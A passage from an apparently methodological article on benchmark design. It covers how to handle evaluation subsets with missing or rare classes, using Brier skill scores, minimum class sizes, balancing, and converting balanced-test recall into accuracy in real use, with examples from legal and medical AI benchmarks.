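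### Excluding, flagging, resampling and correcting

A subset with only one class should not count towards an average or a ranking. Designers can make this rule before they see any results, because it depends only on the labels. Excluding subsets by their results is riskier. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for testing models as judges, measures their agreement with people in different languages and by default excludes languages where kappa could be zero. This is sensible for someone choosing a judge, but an average over the remaining languages would make the judges look better than they are.

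Flagging nearly degenerate subsets is better than excluding them, since the Lithuanian answers do contain some information, but the flag should be based on the size of the smallest class. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on medical prediction, requires at least 50 observations before it reports an AUC for a subgroup. A subgroup of 50 patients would meet this requirement even if only one had the disease, and the AUC would then depend entirely on that patient's rank. A minimum for the smallest class would prevent this. Ovcharov now publishes the number of decisions for every category offered, including those with none, so readers can apply their own minimum.

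Another useful warning sign is the share of answers that name the class a model chooses most often. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports this share for a model that sorts images of tissue into nine classes. With two of the prompts, the model gave the same answer for 98 or 99 of 100 images, so it had practically stopped classifying. Because the test set was balanced, accuracy fell to about 11%, the chance level. A model that answered this way on the Czech decisions could have scored 98%.

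Chance-corrected scores help with skewed subsets but not with degenerate ones. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, compare models that give a probability for each possible answer. They use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the correct answer, so that lower is better:

skill = 1 − Brier score of the model / Brier score of the reference

For skewed tasks, the reference is a program that always gives the actual class proportions as its probabilities. If 97% of items belong to one class, a model that always gives that class a probability of 90% has an accuracy of 97% but a skill of −0.17. On ratings of toxicity, four of the ten hosted models had a skill significantly below zero. One was Jev, the service that misjudged the domains of banking requests and the second-best model on the benchmark's main suite. A model can have negative skill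 and still distinguish toxic text from harmless text, because the reference uses the actual proportion of each rating, which the model has to guess. If all items belong to one class, the reference has a Brier score of 0 and skill is undefined.

If more items from the missing classes exist, collecting them solves the problem directly. In the Czech task on identifying the court, only decisions of the Constitutional Court passed the date filter. Adding older decisions from the other courts would provide all three classes, but models could then use a decision's age to guess the court. Reweighting is a poor substitute even with 59 French appeal decisions, and it is useless when a class has only two items, as in the Czech task on the form of judgments. If each of that task's three classes counted for a third of the score, each of those two decisions would count for almost 17 points.

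A common objection to balancing is that the test no longer resembles real use. In the table with classes A and B, 90% of the model's "B" answers are right on the balanced test, but only 32% are right if B makes up 5% of items. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) therefore reports average precision, a summary of how often a model's positive predictions are right, both for the test set and corrected to the true frequency in the patient population. It argues that only the corrected figure is clinically interpretable.

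The objection applies to how designers report the results more than to how they choose the items. A balanced test measures recall in a rare class far more precisely than a natural sample of the same size, and anyone who knows the real frequencies can convert the result:

accuracy in use = sum over classes of (real share × recall)

A model that correctly labels 98% of a common class and 60% of a rare one scores 79% on a balanced test. If the rare class makes up 5% of real cases, the model's accuracy in use is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 96%. This calculation assumes that the test items within each class resemble those in real use. It also requires the recall for every class, so it cannot be done for the Czech courts.
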